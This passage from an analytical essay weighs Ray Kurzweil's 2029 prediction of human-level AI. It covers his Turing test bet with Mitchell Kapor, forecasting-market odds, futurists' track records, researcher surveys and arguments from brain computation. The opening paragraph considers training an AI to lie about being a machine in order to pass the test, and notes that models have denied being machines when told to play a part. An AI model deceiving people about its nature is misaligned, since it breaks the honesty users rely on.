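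Someone might train an AI to lie as much as the test demands, though a trader quoted on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a page on a play-money prediction market, thought that nobody ever would and that Kurzweil should therefore lose by the letter of the rules. That view seems too strong, because ordinary commercial models have already denied being machines when an experimenter told them to play a part. Kurzweil's side can also choose the computer, so it needs only one willing developer. If no company wants to help, someone could retrain a model like LLaMa, whose weights are public. It would be harder to find someone to pay for months of work on a machine with no other respectable use.

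The same trader denied that it would be cheating for Kapor to win if the machine gave itself away by being too clever. Kapor had argued from the start that *imitating* a person is difficult, and Kurzweil accepted a test of imitation.

### What the forecasters think

Barnett (2020) put the question to Metaculus, a forecasting site, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. By 30 October 2025, the combined forecast from 525 people was an 85 per cent chance that Kurzweil would win. Traders on Manifold were much less sure. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 per cent in July 2025. In November 2025, two similar markets listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52 and 55 per cent.

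All these odds are more than a year old and predate the Finnish experiment, which would probably have raised them a little. The questions' different requirements may explain part of the gap. The July market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so even a brilliant machine would not count if nobody entered it.

The 85 per cent looks too high. On the same day, Metaculus forecasters put the median date for an AI to pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test at May 2029, which implies only a little better than an even chance before 2030. The bet's test is of much the same kind. A rough calculation also gives a lower figure. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody enters a suitable machine, and an 80 per cent chance that judges can't tell it from a person. If it must pass two trials out of three, Kurzweil's chance is

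0.8 × 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.38

with a single session, and about 60 per cent with three. The two 80s are guesses, but the difference between 38 and 60 comes entirely from the extra attempts. If Kurzweil wants to win, he should start raising money for an early session now.

When TWiT asked Kurzweil about the bet in 2025, he replied that the Turing test "is not very well defined", although the bet's version has several pages of rules. The general agreement he expects by 2029 wouldn't win him the bet unless it persuaded Kapor to concede. A pass in 2033, like the one in his film, would come too late.

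## Does AI's progress vindicate the method behind the dates?

AI's progress vindicates the method only partly. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will have picked a better date than most AI researchers did, and he was right that cheap computation would matter enormously. But he expected the software to come from copying the brain, and the cheap hardware in his calculation is arriving later than he predicted. A correct date would be fairly weak evidence for a method that also produced his forecasts for 2019.

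### What counts as a good record?

Most long-range technology forecasts fail. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For Kurzweil's 1999 book, that would mean 2006 to 2012 for the 2009 predictions, 2013 to 2025 for the 2019 predictions and 2020 to 2038 for the 2029 predictions. Human-level AI could arrive nine years late and still count as a success. However, the 14 per cent rate doesn't cover the 2029 predictions, because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

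Luu gave Kurzweil a score of 7 per cent, between those of two other futurists, the physicist Michio Kaku (3 per cent) and the British business writer Patrick Dixon (10 per cent).

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) took a more generous view. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had Arb Research grade predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous for their stories, so he could not be accused of picking people for having been right. Considering only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, he judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor.

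| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues' sample | up to 10 | Event close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| The same | 11 to 20 | The same | 14% |
| Kaku | various | True as written | 3% |
| Kurzweil, Wikipedia's list | various | True as written | 7% |
| Dixon | various | True as written | 10% |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | Correct, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | 32% |
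| Asimov | 30 or more | The same | 44% |
| Clarke | 30 or more | The same | 47% |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 10 | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided verdicts | 48% |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 20 | The same | 26% |

The scoring rules differ too much for the last column to serve as a ranking. If Asimov's 14 ambiguous predictions and near misses count as failures, his score falls from 44 to 35 per cent. Most of the three writers' predictions also had no date, which makes it hard to judge whether they were late. Arb filled in the missing dates with each author's average.

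The difficulty of the predictions matters at least as much. Arb rated each one from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. Of their harder predictions, Clarke got 14 out of 24 right and Heinlein 1 out of 17, a far wider gap than in their overall scores. Nobody has rated Kurzweil's predictions this way.

A single set of verdicts can give several scores, depending on how the verdicts are combined. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's objection to counting votes, retallied the volunteers' verdicts on the 105 statements for 2019. Only 3 statements (3 per cent) counted as true if the average verdict had to round to "true", 6 if the middle verdict had to be "true", and 14 (13 per cent) if the most common one did. The reply's writer thought the strictest rule gave too much power to a few eccentric graders. That criticism seems fair, since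 about thirty people graded each statement.

Few gradings of forecasts can be compared with a clear standard of chance. Kott and Perconti mention an exception from mental health care, in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, and someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's chapters can't be tested this way because he didn't list the possibilities he had rejected.

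Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark for a good score and placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". That rating is reasonable for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions but generous for his 2019 predictions, which scored lower than Heinlein's even though Heinlein was looking at least ten years further ahead.

### What AI researchers expected

We can compare Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI with the views of people who worked on it. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 18 per cent said within fifty years, 41 per cent said later and 41 per cent said never.

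The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013. The median answer gave an even chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2040, or by 2050 among the most-cited researchers. *Making AI Inevitable* points out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences Müller and Bostrom had run, and that people who take AGI seriously were probably more likely to reply. This bias should have made the dates too early, but they were still at least eleven years later than Kurzweil's.

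Grace and others ran bigger surveys, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave even odds of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. Part of the gap with Kurzweil comes from the definition, since a machine could pass a Turing test long before it did everything better and more cheaply. Wording also made a large difference within the surveys. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the automation of all *occupations* at 2116, almost seventy years after their date for all tasks.

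The 2023 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 14 per cent by 2029, so the typical researcher thought Kurzweil's date unlikely but not absurd.

Experts have a poor record of predicting AI timelines, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues describe how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider with no expertise in computing, attacked the field's optimism in 1965 and turned out to be right about many of its difficulties. They still thought that outsiders are usually wrong, and that AI researchers in 1965 had decent reasons to ignore him.

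By 2026 Kurzweil's date no longer looked early. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and to become far more capable than any human soon afterwards. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, however, calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*).

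The newer forecasters have mostly changed their minds after watching language models improve. Their agreement with Kurzweil is a reason to take 2029 seriously, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone could have worked out that date in 1999.

### The Stanford meeting

Kurzweil tells of experts at the Stanford conference who agreed that human-level machines would come but thought they were a hundred years off. He probably means "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford on 1 April 2000. If so, the symposium's title already included the hundred-year horizon. The speakers also disagreed more than Kurzweil's story suggests. One of them, Moravec, expected at about that time that robots would have human intellect by 2040. No published vote from the meeting seems to exist.

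The 2006 poll makes half of Kurzweil's story believable. Many researchers then thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, so "a century" was probably a common opinion in 2000. The other half, that researchers agreed it would come at all, is much harder to believe, because two in five of those polled in 2006 said it never would. *Making AI Inevitable* quotes Goertzel writing in 2007 that "the vast majority" of AI researchers were "deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. If anything, Kurzweil's version understates how much opposition he faced.

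### Cheap computation

The case for vindication starts with Kurzweil's consistency. He has kept his date for AI at 2029 for more than two decades, through long periods when it looked silly, while moving his date for longevity escape velocity eighteen years later. Critics can hold him to that fixed date, whereas someone who announces every year that AI is twenty years away can be roughly right without committing to one.

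His general reason has held up too. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after less than a week of training on two consumer graphics cards. Its basic method dated from the 1980s, and the main changes since then were faster hardware and far more labelled pictures. Language models later improved as developers trained bigger networks on more text. In 1999 many researchers had lost interest in neural networks, but Kurzweil expected them to do most of the world's computing. Accepting his view would have prepared someone better for the 2010s than waiting for a theory of how words get their meaning.

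This supports Kurzweil mainly on direction, which Williams separates from speed and scale. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post based on its writer's reading of old predictions, gives a similar impression that futurists generally foresaw what would become feasible much better than educated opinion did, but were often too optimistic about timing and showed little ability to foresee social effects.

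AI's progress has also depended on heavy spending by investors, which Kurzweil could not have predicted from his 1999 chart. The chart tracked how much computing power $1,000 would buy, but companies train their best models on tens of thousands of chips at once.

### Right date, wrong route

Kurzweil expected a cheap machine with the brain's computing power to come first, and engineers then to spend about a decade copying the brain's structure. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, it will come three to fifteen years before that machine, based on his 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power, and developers will have built it by training networks on text. His two errors would then have cancelled out. Hardware has improved more slowly than he expected, but developers would not have needed machines that cheap or a map of the brain.

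Kurzweil deserves some credit for his software forecast, because he told Kapor that a machine would learn by reading. But he expected engineers to give it a brain-like design first, whereas language models acquired much of their ability from the reading itself.

The route AI took matters for deciding whether to believe Kurzweil about 2045, though not to someone who only wanted to know the year. His 2045 date depends on tiny machines connecting people's brains to computers, and success with text does nothing to bring those closer.

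### Can the size of a brain date AI?

The estimate of the brain's computing power might also be the wrong starting point. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued this in an imaginary conversation with Moravec. The date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power people can afford in each year
- how much they know in each year about building minds
- how much computing power a mind takes to build, given that knowledge

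Only the first can be graphed neatly. Yudkowsky compared the problem to his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing the current minimum.

He also gave reasons why a machine might need much less computing power than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do huge numbers of things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. Neurons also use roughly half a million times the minimum energy physically required for their computation. The estimate based on the brain could therefore be far too high. It could also be too low if engineers don't know how to design such a machine, in which case the date depends on how fast they learn.

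The argument is slightly unfair to Moravec, because Yudkowsky describes him as predicting strong AI by about 2010, not just the hardware for it. It works better against Kurzweil, who later did name a year for the AI itself.

The essay was largely aimed at a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, which used several comparisons with biology to estimate when AI would arrive. Karnofsky replied that such comparisons can help set rough limits, even if they can't identify a specific year. Once people can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, building AI no longer depends on finding a better idea.

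Cotra's husband defended the report along similar lines in a comment on *dan luu on futurist predictions*. Luu had thought that a sixfold change in computing power moved the report's estimate from 34 to 52 per cent, which would have made the estimate absurdly sensitive. The change required was nearly a thousandfold, and Luu corrected his post. The report spreads its probability over about twenty powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in affordable computing adds roughly 5 percentage points.

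On that basis, we can infer little from the brain about any one year. At Kurzweil's rate of a doubling every year, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years, so each year gets about 1.5 per cent of the probability. The five years from 2027 to 2031 together get about 7.5 per cent, and so do many other five-year periods.

There is one striking coincidence in favour of brain estimates. If a machine ran at Kurzweil's 1999 speed for the brain for thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, it would do

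2 × 10^16 × 9.5 × 10^8 = 1.9 × 10^25 calculations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. GPT-4 was a milestone, although it fell well short of human level. Its training can be compared with thirty years of one person's thinking, but Cotra's report also considered all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution, which comes to about 10^41 operations. Someone free to choose between those two comparisons afterwards can find a match for almost any machine.

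AI could still come soon. Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say which operations would produce a machine smarter than people, so the claim that machines will soon build one is speculation. Häggström answers that this argument would also rule out forecasting almost any invention before somebody knows how to make it. Not knowing the mechanism is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, which can still include 2029.

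### The knife-edge

In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), the economist John Quiggin found a different weakness in *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that only the book's appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously. He thought progress outside computing had become very slow, and noted that his copy of the book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one sent by steamship.

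Quiggin, a sceptic, assumed that computing power would double every two years, which would multiply it by about a thousand in twenty years. Kurzweil assumed that it would double every year, which would multiply it by about a million. At the rates Epoch AI later measured for graphics chips, computing power per dollar increases by a factor of about 300 to 800 over twenty years, so Quiggin's hardware forecast was closer.

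His main argument was about what happens to the rest of the economy as computing gets cheaper. It depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If *p* is the price of a unit of computing, total spending on it is proportional to

*p*^(1 − *ε*)

If the price of computing falls to a hundredth of its old level, the effect depends on *ε*. With *ε* at 0.8, spending on computing falls to 40 per cent of its old level, computing becomes almost free, and everything else carries on much as before. With *ε* at 1.2, spending rises to two and a half times its old level. Computing then makes up a growing share of the economy, which starts to grow roughly as fast as computing does. Only a value very close to 1 gives the steady growth of recent decades, and John Q called this a knife-edge. He wasn't convinced that the Singularity was near, but he thought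 even a small chance of the faster growth was worth planning for.

Quiggin came across the review again in October 2026 and reprinted it. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he said that Kurzweil's book had "previewed nearly all of the claims we've been reading lately", and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke fits the field better than it fits Kurzweil, because the predicted date for fusion keeps moving and his date for human-level AI hasn't.

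A month later, Quiggin (2026) described two possibilities in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. If superintelligent agents become real, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but change others little, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He thought the second possibility looked "a bit more plausible" but that nobody could be sure.

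Recent chip sales seem to suggest the opposite. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the amount of AI computing a dollar could buy grew 2.5 times, and the amount people bought grew forty times. Taken at face value, those figures imply an elasticity of about 4. But buyers were also betting on future customers, and Quiggin asks whether those customers will ever pay enough to cover the cost.

If he is right about the second possibility, machines could match human experts at a great deal of intellectual work by 2029 without a Singularity following. Kurzweil's date would then be right, but the general law behind it would still be wrong. Economists cited in *Making AI Inevitable* estimate that research productivity has been halving about every thirteen years, which is further evidence against that law.

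### Some dates will be close

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared Kurzweil's ethical outlook but not his optimism, and complained that Kurzweil sees "Moore's-Law-type exponential trajectories" everywhere, including in economic output and the resolution of brain scans. A forecaster who extends that many curves will get some of them right. The same habit led Kurzweil to predict, wrongly, that human life expectancy would exceed one hundred by 2019.

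There have also been many forecasters. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extended a law of acceleration based on the doubling of coal output. *Making AI Inevitable* recounts that he concluded progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That is only four years from Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but nobody takes the closeness of the two dates as evidence that coal output predicts AI.

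Sceptics who fit curves have the same trouble. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil who prefers S-curves, fitted one to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72 per cent. American use has since reached about 92 per cent.

A small calculation shows how far one success should raise our trust. Imagine twenty forecasters, one of whom has a method that usually gets the timing of AI right. Say that this forecaster has a 60 per cent chance of naming a date within two years of the real one, and that each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of doing so by luck. On average there will be 0.6 successes from the good method and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 from luck. The chance that a successful forecaster has the good method is then

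0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.9) = 0.24

or 24 per cent, up from 5 per cent beforehand. That is a big rise, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

Kurzweil's other predictions also belong in the calculation. If a bad method is three times as likely as a good one to produce a record as poor as his for 2019, the 24 per cent falls to about 10 per cent. The table shows how much the result depends on the chance of getting a date right by luck.

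| Chance of a lucky date | Trust after a success in 2029 | After counting the 2019 record too |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 34% |
| 10% | 24% | 10% |
| 20% | 14% | 5% |

All of these inputs are guesses, and the success hasn't happened yet. Kurzweil's admirers would choose the first row, because most experts thought 2029 very unlikely. The spread of dates from the brain estimates suggests something nearer the second row.

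There is also an argument for the third row. *Making AI Inevitable* warns that belief in AGI reinforces itself. Companies and governments that think AGI is coming race to build it first, and if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Kurzweil's books helped to spread the belief. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has said that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* shaped his expectation of AGI in about 2028. Belief can't make a bad idea work, but it can attract funding for many attempts. If Kurzweil's forecast helped to bring in the money and the people, its success would be less surprising even if his arithmetic had no predictive value, and trust in the method would remain at its initial 5 per cent.
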